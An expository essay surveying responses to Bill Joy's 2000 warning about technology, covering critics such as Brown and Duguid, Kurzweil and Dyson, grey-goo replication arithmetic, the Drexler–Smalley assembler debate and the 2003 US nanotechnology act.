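Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive and Joy's boss, praised Joy's record of seeing things early and thought that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking" about what he had raised. Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, sent two words, "Extraordinary article." Neither man said that Joy was right. Another reader pointed out that the issue containing the essay also had an advertisement in which Sun told people who wouldn't take part to get out of the way.

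The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Kroto shared Joy's apprehension, and the physicist Mel Schwartz, also a Nobel laureate, thought the problems were probably more serious and closer than most people imagined. Richard Wallace, who had written a chat program called Alice, complained that most people in robotics and AI were barely making a living, and that the last thing their small companies needed was regulation or publicity that frightened investors.

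Critics often thanked Joy for raising the subject but rejected much of what he said. Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for supercomputing, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable and thought engineers had a duty to join it. A friend asked a Beliefnet columnist to write something that would stop Joy's media success. In *Bill Joy Killjoy* (2000), the columnist replied that Joy's fears were at least half right, though he doubted the part about robots.

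Joy defended his views in person on 1 April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists nine speakers, including Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. An attendee wrote in Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that the audience filled the lecture hall and then an overflow room. The attendee found Joy extremely compelling but couldn't tell what form of restraint he wanted.

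### The charge of Luddism

Some critics treated Joy as an enemy of technology. Virginia Postrel, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote in *Joy, to the World* that his essay was "the same old attack on the open society, just wrapped in cool clothes". Enemies of technology are usually called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

The label "Luddite" fits Joy badly, since he designed computer systems for a living and stayed at Sun for three more years. It also concerns his temperament and does not answer his argument. Joy had made this point himself about a much harder case, writing that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite but that saying so did not dismiss his argument.

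The word "Luddite" had already caused a small quarrel. Joy defended two critics of genetically modified crops against being called Luddites, and cited an article by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook. Easterbrook wrote to *Wired* that the *New York Times* had put the word in his headline and that he had never used it in the text. He thought engineered crops were morally essential because the world would need much more food, but he mostly agreed with Joy about genetically engineering people and creating artificial life.

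### Tunnel vision and the missing brakes

Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, told *Wired* that of course there were brakes, and that he more often wondered where the gas pedals were. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, developed the same idea into an argument. Their first reply appeared in *The Industry Standard*, a business magazine, on 13 April 2000.

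In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that warnings like Joy's suffer from "tunnel vision". They focus on the technology and overlook the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who do most to slow it down. Optimists make the same mistake. In the 1950s they promised a nuclear power plant in every home, reasoning that reactors would keep getting smaller and cheaper. Environmental campaigns, accidents, regulation and treaties then slowed nuclear power to a crawl.

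Brown and Duguid wrote a longer version for a book the next year. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) traced the household reactor to a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, who in 1940 imagined a plant the size of a typewriter powering a car. As late as 1974, experts were predicting about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

Their other main example was genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in 1999. Within about a year, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and companies faced boycotts on several continents. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with harvests the maize had contaminated.

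They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of treating every step after the first as trivial. They found three such leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a designed plague, from computer simulations of nanomachines to runaway ones, and from a self-copying peptide to a species of robots. This criticism has held up well, as nobody has made the second or third leap in the 26 years since. The first was always the shortest, because an engineer who starts with a natural virus doesn't have to invent replication.

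Their examples of brakes are less convincing than they were. In 2001 they quoted a supporter of food biotechnology who had pronounced it "dead". But more than 90% of American maize and soya is now genetically engineered, and farmers in Brazil and Argentina plant engineered crops on a huge scale. European opposition held the technology back mostly in Europe, and such a limited effect is a serious weakness in a brake on any technology whose accidents can cross borders.

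Social constraints also work best on people who need customers, permits or investors. Nuclear power stations cost billions and are impossible to hide, but Joy warned that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. A boycott that could stop a seed company would not stop someone who wants to release a plague. Brown and Duguid therefore answered Joy's fear of commerce better than his fear of a lone attacker like Kaczynski.

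In 2001 they did address the danger from individuals, arguing that laboratories belong to networks in which people constantly watch each other's work, which makes a release less likely and easier to trace. That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded years later that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. His colleagues' scrutiny had not prevented the attack. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the attack was far smaller than what Joy had in mind.

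They also argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change. Hand-washing, sanitary codes and the reporting of infectious diseases all work this way. They added that a virus does badly if it is too deadly, because it kills the hosts it needs. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because someone designing a weapon wouldn't care whether the virus survived in the long run. Moravec, who had no sympathy for relinquishment, conceded at Stanford that diseases tend to grow milder in the long run but that a new mutation can be incredibly virulent in the short run, according to organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*.

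Brown and Duguid thought Joy might help prevent what he predicted, as they believed Thomas Malthus had. In 1798 Malthus argued that population would outgrow food, and his figures implied 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. Population instead grew about sixfold, and farm output kept up. By Brown and Duguid's own account, this was mainly because of more productive farming and the move to cities. Neither owed much to Malthus, so he seems more likely to have been wrong than to have prevented a famine. Joy's warning could still plausibly help prevent what he predicted, but that possibility makes it hard to test, since a century without a catastrophe could mean either that people listened or that there had been little to fear.

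### What machines could not learn

Brown and Duguid supported their reassurance by claiming that robots were "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. In 2001 they added a poll from a robotics conference at MIT, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

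This was a fair enough description of the robots of 2000 but a badly wrong guide to the future. The language models of 2026 learned grammar, translation and programming from examples, and they can talk about almost any subject. Brown and Duguid had said artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor until it could "enter a debate, sing in a choir, take a class, survive a committee meeting". Software now routinely enters debates. The claim has held up better for household robots, which are still clumsy.

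The argument that society can slow a technology down holds even if machines can learn, because legislators and customers can slow those machines too. But learning machines leave less time for the response Brown and Duguid had in mind. They wanted people to invent new institutions with as much energy as they put into new technology, and pointed to the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust laws and a wave of new associations. That kind of response took decades, which was less worrying when intelligent machines seemed very far away.

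### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil's predictions had started Joy worrying, and Kurzweil did not try to talk him out of it. In his letter to *Wired*, he wrote that they both wanted technology to advance and both thought people had to deal with its dark side. They disagreed over the "granularity" of the relinquishment Joy proposed, meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at once. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), a fuller rebuttal published that October, he asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of Joy's remedy.

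Kurzweil opposed banning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He argued that honest researchers would stop while the work continued underground, leaving all the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. Society would also lose the researchers who could have built defences. In a later exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001), he added that nanotechnology was the end point of a general trend towards smaller devices, and that a great many projects were pursuing it for different purposes, so there was no single programme to cancel.

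Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular dangerous things within a field while continuing with the rest. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, for example, were meant to keep researchers from building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Researchers could still make new materials, sensors and drugs, and even study replication that works only under artificial conditions. Kurzweil didn't think such limits would solve the problem by themselves. He wanted them to allow time for building defences, and combined them with professional codes, regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

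Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, liked the idea of granularity and added a test. He was suspicious of any relinquishment that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement". If inspectors can catch illegal nanomachines only by using advanced nanomachines of their own, the ban leaves the enforcers with a monopoly on the technology.

Other critics thought enforcement would be intolerable as well as difficult. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, predicted that it would create a worldwide police state that worked about as well as the war on drugs. Postrel thought Joy's inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and bathroom on a planet with six billion potential developers. She also thought China and India would never give up a technology that promised to end poverty. Instead of relinquishment, she wanted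 resilience, meaning as many ways as possible to recover from a disaster. She pointed out that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept its vaccines and its Centers for Disease Control.

Postrel cited Iraq as an example of how easily a government can hide forbidden weapons. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had got rid of its chemical and biological stockpiles in the 1990s. International inspections had achieved more than most people in Washington believed, although Iraq did conceal its biological programme from the inspectors until 1995. Her point about garages is stronger, since inspectors in Iraq at least knew which country to search.

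Jim Clark, the founder of Netscape, wrote that if someone is going to discover a dangerous thing, it is better for enlightened people to find it first, as Einstein had wanted when he feared a German bomb. Joy had already addressed this example in his essay, pointing out that work on the American bomb continued after Germany surrendered, even though the German threat had been the reason for starting it.

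A reasonable reply to Kurzweil's warning about research going underground is that secret work usually goes more slowly, because people in hiding can't easily publish, recruit, buy specialised equipment or ask for help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists in the early 1990s, and it still failed to make a working biological weapon. The Soviet programme succeeded in secret, but with the resources of a superpower. So a ban could leave outlaws with a larger share of the expertise but less capable than if they could copy from open research. Whether that is safer depends on how much the defenders lose, and the answer must differ between technologies.

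Joy and Kurzweil may not have been very far apart. Joy never listed what he wanted to forbid, so nobody could say how broad his relinquishment was. In 2005 they jointly objected to publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, a very fine-grained form of relinquishment. The objection to a broad ban is still valid, and it has held up better than most of the replies to Joy because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A ban would be harder to enforce if the dangerous technology turned out to be easy to make, and unnecessary if it turned out to be impossible.

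Some of Kurzweil's allies thought that nobody could stop these technologies. Moravec told the Stanford audience that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", since even a small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He expected society to develop something like an immune system. An engineered disease might do considerable damage at first, but then a thousand times as many people as had created it would work on a remedy. Having more scientists helps a lot if there is time, but a disease can spread around the world in weeks, and adding scientists does not speed up vaccine testing in proportion.

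### Dyson and the freedom to find out

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, shared Joy's worry about the twenty-first century but disagreed about which machines were dangerous. In his letter to *Wired* he wrote that the real dangers came from biotechnology, because anyone who built a self-reproducing robot would use the far more flexible designs that biologists were discovering. He admired the biologists' record of restraint and feared that Joy's article would create distrust between people who needed to cooperate.

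In January 2001, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Joy and Dyson debated whether technology was out of control. The organisers wanted an interesting debate, so Joy took an extreme precautionary position and they asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one. Dyson published his account in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2003, as part of a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about swarming nanorobots. He quoted the programme Joy had set out in the *Washington Post*. Besides the oath and relinquishment proposed in his essay, Joy asked for stricter liability that would make companies insure themselves, an international body to examine the dangers of new technologies in public, and international controls on knowledge and technologies judged too dangerous for commercial release.

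Dyson attacked relinquishment and the international controls as censorship of scientific inquiry. He contrasted people who forbid anything that carries a risk of major disaster, whatever the benefits, with people who weigh the risks against the benefits and count lost freedom as a harm. Joy became the spokesman for the first view. This was a little unfair, since he had accepted golden rice, but the format of the debate encouraged it.

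Dyson based his defence of freedom on John Milton's *Areopagitica* of 1644, written when Parliament required a licence to print any book. Milton agreed that books could do terrible harm, but thought the authorities should punish a book only after it had done some damage, rather than suppress it in advance. Dyson proposed applying the same argument to experiments. He knew the objection that an organism's escape is irreversible, and replied that seventeenth-century books had been deadly too. Religious doctrine had helped to cause the Thirty Years' War, which was still devastating Germany when Milton wrote.

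The comparison is better than it first looks, but it fails for the cases Joy cared about most. Punishing people after they cause harm requires survivors to carry out the punishment and an offender who minds being punished. Germany was able to recover even from the Thirty Years' War, but it would be strange to wait for the damage before restricting an experiment that might end the human species.

Dyson's favourite example also weakens his case. He praised the biologists' pause in gene-splicing and the guidelines that followed it, which he credited with twenty-five years free of serious health hazards. But he says the guidelines forbade the most dangerous experiments outright, and Milton's rule would not allow a ban on experiments before they had done any harm. Dyson could reply that the biologists had restrained themselves, which isn't censorship. But by 2003 Joy also wanted scientific communities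 to police themselves, so the two men were closer on this point than the debate suggests.

Larry Smarr, a computer scientist in San Diego who had helped organise public education about nuclear war in the 1980s, wanted a new conference modelled on Asilomar. He admitted in his letter to *Wired* that the danger Asilomar addressed had been very remote and containment very expensive. In his view, the benefit was that the public came to trust the biologists and the field flourished. This is a good reason to hold such a conference, but it shows little about whether one would contain a likely danger.

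Dyson supported Joy's case on treaties better than Joy had himself. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but still thought the world was much better off with it. Without a treaty, no country would have legal grounds to complain about another's biological weapons or act against them. Joy could have defended his example of relinquishment the same way, by arguing that the ban is useful even when countries violate it.

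Kevin Finneran, who edited a science policy journal, sided with Dyson in *Weapons and Hope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He took Dyson to mean that nobody can predict the risks or benefits of a major discovery in its early stages, so people should proceed and deal with dangers as they emerge. Finneran also quoted an older remark of Dyson's, that however crazy an act is, if it is physically possible, one technological society in a million might feel driven to do it. Applied to individuals instead of societies, this is very nearly Joy's argument.

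At Stanford, Merkle had made a more practical case for research. He argued that nobody yet knew whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders, and that only further research could settle it. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. The Slashdot summary described this as embarrassing. A commenter who had also been there disagreed, and reported that Joy then asked for a show of hands. About half of the audience thought nanotechnology favoured attack and about a third thought it favoured defence. When Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds raised their hands, so some people must have voted more than once.

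Merkle's call for more study was honest, but research that reveals an advantage for attackers may also show them how to use it. Joy wanted to stop before that point, but he would have had to decide without knowing what the research would find, and might have given up a good defence. Neither man had a solution to this problem. In practice, it helps to ask whether defenders would learn more than attackers from a particular experiment, since the question is almost impossible to answer for a whole field.

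### Doubts about the dangers themselves

Others thought Joy feared things that might never exist. One letter writer reminded *Wired* that people still couldn't produce a word processor without bugs or land a probe safely on Mars. Jim Davies, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, wrote that much of the best AI research didn't strain existing computers, because the bottleneck was understanding intelligence. The computer scientist John Holland similarly said at Stanford that software had improved far more slowly than hardware. He gave the example of the board game Go, arguing that it has so many more possible positions than chess that faster chips alone would not master it.

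Holland was right that computers needed better methods to play Go well, but that reassurance didn't last. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using neural networks that had learned from human games and from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo also needed fast chips to run these networks.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment, as Kurzweil did, but for a different reason. He argued that people had always been bad at judging where a technology would lead, so they shouldn't give one up because of a prediction. Faster chips, he wrote, would not necessarily get smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". His own laboratory had programs that understood speech when the subject was the weather or airline bookings, but he didn't call them intelligent. He saw no basis for asserting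 that machine intelligence would or would not be achieved.

Kurzweil answered that a technology can be dangerous well below human intelligence. Dertouzos had implied that replication was harder than intelligence, but Kurzweil pointed out that computer viruses copy themselves very well without being intelligent, and that engineered biological viruses were not far behind. This is a good reply because it shows that a sceptic about AI has no particular reason to be relaxed about genetics, even though Joy had put them in one argument.

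Dertouzos also argued that good and evil lie in people, not in tools, so the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology should match the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. Even if that is true, the harm can grow, because the ratio leaves out how much one person can do, which was Joy's worry. Suppose one person in a hundred million wants to kill as many strangers as possible. In a world of six billion, that makes sixty people. If the number each can kill rises from a hundred to a million, the number they can kill between them rises from 6,000 to 60 million, even though the ratio of good to evil people hasn't changed.

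George Gilder and Richard Vigilante wrote the most political reply, "Stop everything…IT'S TECHNO-HORROR!", published in the conservative magazine *The American Spectator* in March 2001. Its blurb, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated*, accused Joy of wanting to call the police on science and declared the Left "OverJoyed". Kurzweil, whom Joy had first met at Gilder's conference, responded at length. He also opposed relinquishing broad areas of technology, but criticised Gilder and Vigilante for doubting that the dangers were feasible. He didn't want the case for progress to depend on the dangers being imaginary.

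Max More, a philosopher who promoted the use of technology to improve human beings, was on Kurzweil's side but was less polite about Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking about future technologies, which More knew well. The charge seems overstated, since Joy had drawn on Drexler, Moravec, Leslie and Kurzweil himself. Joy had read much of the literature on the dangers but comparatively little on how societies regulate risky things, which is roughly what Brown and Duguid complained about.

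Kurzweil was confident that the dangers were feasible, but his timeline for self-replicating nanotechnology now looks too short. In Partisan Review (2002), he describes how a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Harvard told him that such technology would not run amok for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but he believed the rate was doubling every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2002 rate, it yields twenty years of progress. The second, at four times, yields forty, and five more years at eight times yield another forty. A hundred years of progress would therefore take twenty-five years, ending in about 2027. As of October 2026, nobody has built a nanoscale machine that can copy itself from raw materials, and nobody appears to be close.

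## Self-replicating machines and nanotechnology policy in the United States and Britain

### The doubling arithmetic

Drexler's fear of grey goo comes from simple arithmetic. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined a replicator made of a few assembler arms, a device for reading instructions off a tape, and a simple computer. The parts came to fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. If the machine placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which he noted is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the whole passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

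Each machine, including each new copy, builds another in 1,000 seconds, so the population doubles in that time. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which turn one machine into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine built copies, it would make 36 in the same ten hours.

That many machines would still be hard to see. If their atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, together they would weigh just over a milligram. They would reach a tonne after 66 doublings, a little over eighteen hours from the start. After 106 doublings, or less than thirty hours, they would outweigh all the carbon in living things. Half of that growth would come in the last 17 minutes, so someone watching for damage would see almost nothing until very near the end.

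Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, where the doubling stops when the chemicals run out. His calculation also assumes that the machines never break. Freitas and Merkle point out that a real replicator would probably wear out after some number of copies, but this would limit growth much less than a shortage of raw materials or energy. If every machine failed after making two copies, the population would still grow by about 62% every 1,000 seconds.

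### Waste heat and warning time

Robert Freitas wrote *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) in response to the discussion that Joy's essay had started, and cited the essay as his first reference. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of the environment. Freitas worked for Zyvex, a Texas company founded to develop assemblers, so he had an interest in the research going ahead, but he set out his calculations in enough detail for others to check.

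Freitas first considered where the machines could get carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, and carbon is about a thousand times scarcer in the Earth's crust than in living matter. Plants and animals would provide both, so they would be the obvious source. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed them down, such machines could consume the biosphere in about three hours.

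The wind would take about a month to carry the replicators around the world from a single place. An attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places at once, and with a million evenly spaced sites the spread would take only 40 minutes. Existing designs also required much more sulphur than living things contain, which might slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Freitas thought better designs could reduce some of these shortages.

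Waste heat is harder to avoid. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Suppose the machines have already converted half of the biosphere and are about to convert the rest. To keep the Earth's average temperature from rising above *T*, in kelvin, this last doubling must take at least

*t* ≈ *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

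*E* is the waste heat from the last doubling, in joules, and 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts is the power the Earth receives from sunlight. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules, which makes *E* about 5 × 10²³ joules. Drexler thought that extremely efficient machines might in principle release only a thousandth as much.

| Average surface temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
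|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Machines would therefore have to work slowly to go unnoticed. Freitas put the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists near 4°C of warming. This was cautious, since they would notice a much smaller unexplained rise. Faster machines would be detected sooner. If they multiplied at full speed until the average temperature reached 27°C, they would reach that heat limit at only 0.001% of the biosphere's mass. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months.

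The results in the table depend heavily on the assumed efficiency. Freitas had good reason to doubt the right-hand column, because nobody had a design that came close to it. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants take in about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they fix. But his calculation shows only how long the machines would need to consume everything. An average temperature of 27°C would already be a catastrophe for people, even if the machines never finished, and the warning is useful only if someone has a way to stop them.

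Freitas's most worrying case is an airborne machine. If it contained only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, it could get its raw materials from the atmosphere and its power from sunlight. He calculated that the smallest version able to survive ultraviolet light would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the swarm would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Instruments at the time could detect a change of about 1% in sunlight, so people would have roughly three and a half hours' notice. Better dust monitors might find the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but at the same growth rate that would give only about 14 hours' notice.

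Freitas nevertheless concluded that every case he examined seemed to allow early detection, though three and a half hours is not much time. He proposed building a million depots around the world, each ready to release 88 kilograms of nanorobots carrying a very fine net. Together the nanorobots could sweep the atmosphere in about a day. The swarm's growth would slow once it had blocked its own sunlight, giving the defenders time to catch up.

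It isn't clear that anyone could build these airborne machines. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) thought it "pretty questionable" that a replicator could do without other elements, because most of the larger designs needed them. Freitas himself called it very difficult.

He called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves, for satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots, and for a long-term research programme on defences. He exempted living organisms from the moratorium because laboratories already followed guidelines for them.

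Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2000 Joy called a defensive shield of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone using it. They gave the same answer as Kurzweil, that a ban would mainly hold back the defenders. By late 2003 Joy had moved some way towards their view, and spoke of the need to "give the good guys a head start". But Freitas's proposed moratorium was itself a fine-grained relinquishment, since it would have banned the machine Joy feared most.

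### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

All of this was irrelevant if nobody could build an assembler. The best-known person to argue that nobody could was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. Smalley was also a leading campaigner for federal spending on nanotechnology.

In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which appeared in September 2001, Smalley asked how soon we would see the tiny robots that Drexler imagined. "The simple answer is never," he wrote. He started from the fact that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby. A robot that wanted to put an atom in a particular place would have to control its neighbours as well, and would need an additional arm for each of them. This led to two problems:

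- Fat fingers: the arms are themselves made of atoms, and there isn't room for all of them in a space about a nanometre across.
- Sticky fingers: the atom being moved will bond to the arm that is holding it, so the arm often won't be able to let go in the right spot.

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long excerpts and said they contained nothing really new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms. Both phrases had already appeared in an interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* in November 1997, well before Joy's essay.

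Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, answered later in 2001 that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. Drexler repeated the charge in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed in December 2003 with three other letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler said that an assembler would position reactive molecules and let them bond in the usual way, and that, like an enzyme or a ribosome, it would not need "Smalley fingers".

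This was a good answer to the original objection. Since ribosomes work, no general law of chemistry can make molecular machines too fat or too sticky to build anything. There was also some evidence from outside biology. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up single molecules of carbon monoxide and bond them to iron atoms, but only one molecule at a time, in a vacuum and at a temperature close to absolute zero.

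Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get one. Enzymes work in water, and living things make wood and bone but never crystals of silicon or steel. Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they had to work in water. Otherwise they would need a kind of chemistry that Smalley said "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

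Drexler replied that his machines would use no enzymes and no swarms of roaming robots. He now described a desktop-sized "nanofactory" in which conveyors would carry molecules to fixed devices that pushed them together in the right position. Because the molecules would meet only where the designer wanted, they would have few chances to react wrongly. He expected such a factory to perform millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

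Smalley thought Drexler was living in a "pretend world where atoms go where you want". He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but most of the time it is the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very small number of reactions would work reliably in this way.

Their real disagreement was about the length of that list, and neither man could settle it. A factory needs many different reactions, and each must almost never fail. With one error per million atoms placed, a machine of a billion atoms would contain a thousand errors. Drexler's calculations suggested that errors could be far rarer, and he pointed out that the calculations had survived ten years of scrutiny. But few chemists had tried to test them in a laboratory. Smalley's experience as a chemist was a reason for doubt, but it did not prove his 2001 claim that assemblers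 were impossible.

Commentators sympathetic to Drexler thought he had won. The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him since he set out his ideas rigorously in 1992. This oddly puts the burden of proof on his critics, when an engineer who proposes a machine normally has to show that it works. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would help fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, and complained that Smalley was denying both its promise and its dangers.

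The quarrel was partly about money. Smalley believed talk of dangerous nanorobots threatened public support for nanotechnology. Baum cites Joy's essay as one of two notable examples of such talk. Drexler thought calming people with false claims of impossibility would eventually backfire. Smalley ended his last letter by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

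### Drexler's second thoughts

Drexler had already moved away from roaming replicators in his 1992 technical work. In June 2004 he told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The same year he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that useful nanotechnology doesn't require self-replicating machines. According to the extracts in Freitas and Merkle, they thought a nanofactory could be safe if its parts couldn't move, feed on natural materials or mutate. They thought someone could still build a foraging replicator, but with "great difficulty and little incentive".

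Phoenix's centre explained why grey goo was unlikely to start by accident. The machine would have to:

- travel through the environment
- protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light
- carry a complete set of plans for itself
- digest whatever it happened to find
- turn the result into working parts.

A fixed factory needs none of the first four abilities in that form, and its tiny tools would be useless if removed. The centre concluded that molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo accidentally. That is too confident, since nobody has fully designed such a factory, but the reasoning is sound because a broken part would not give the factory abilities it was built without.

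This argument weakens Joy's case, because he had treated self-replication as something that came with the technology, whereas Drexler now presented it as an option that a designer could leave out. It doesn't rule out someone building a replicator deliberately, which Drexler and Phoenix acknowledged by writing that its construction "can and should be prohibited". They considered weapons and an arms race a more serious danger, because governments would actually want to pay for those.

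### What Congress did

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research, at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. He asked Congress for nearly $500 million. Joy's essay appeared in March, too late to have prompted the programme but just as officials were explaining nanotechnology to the public.

In September of that year the National Science Foundation held a workshop on nanotechnology's societal implications, and it published the report in March 2001. The participants recommended that federally funded nanotechnology centres include social and economic research in their work. Their volume of papers also contained Brown and Duguid's longer reply to Joy.

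Little money followed at first. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the foundation had invited research on societal implications in 2001 but had received few proposals and funded none. The panel blamed how the foundation had organised the competition. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers, societal implications were one of six optional topics, and the review committees included no social scientists.

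The House Committee on Science took up the subject on 9 April 2003, while it was considering a bill to put the initiative into law. The briefing paper in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) introduces the public debate with Joy's essay. It notes that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction, "but his article did energize a debate". It then mentions Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* before turning to the less dramatic question of whether very small particles might be toxic.

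The four witnesses wanted different things. Kurzweil opposed any broad ban and asked for more work on defensive technologies. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University for studying nanomaterials in the body and the environment, asked for early research on their safety. She warned that public opinion could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified food.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, asked for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as juries are, to examine the questions nanotechnology raised. He was wary of creating a profession of nanotechnology ethicists because he thought bioethicists rarely said no to anything. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, asked for a scientific review of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. This was sensible, because Congress needed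 some idea of whether assemblers could exist before deciding how much to worry about them.

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003, two days after the cover date of the magazine that carried the Drexler–Smalley letters. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, or less than 1%, though other agencies could also fund safety research.

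The act requires the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Few politicians took that idea seriously in 2003, when the act was passed. The phrase probably came from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the House committee who had long been interested in the subject. The clause only requires officials to make sure that such concerns "are considered", and does not restrict any research.

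The act gave Winner something close to what he had asked for. It calls for regular public discussions through "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". In 2008, for example, researchers brought together 74 people at six sites around the country to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Under the act, officials must consider suggestions from such discussions but don't have to follow them.

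The act also ordered the National Research Council to study whether the country needed standards or guidelines for the responsible development of nanotechnology. The subjects to be studied included self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments and defensive technologies. This part of the law is the closest to Joy's essay.

Peterson's request fared worse. The House bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final act ordered one on the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", which is a different process. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Chemists already knew that this worked. The dispute was over whether a machine could put molecules where its designer wanted them, as molecular manufacturing would require.

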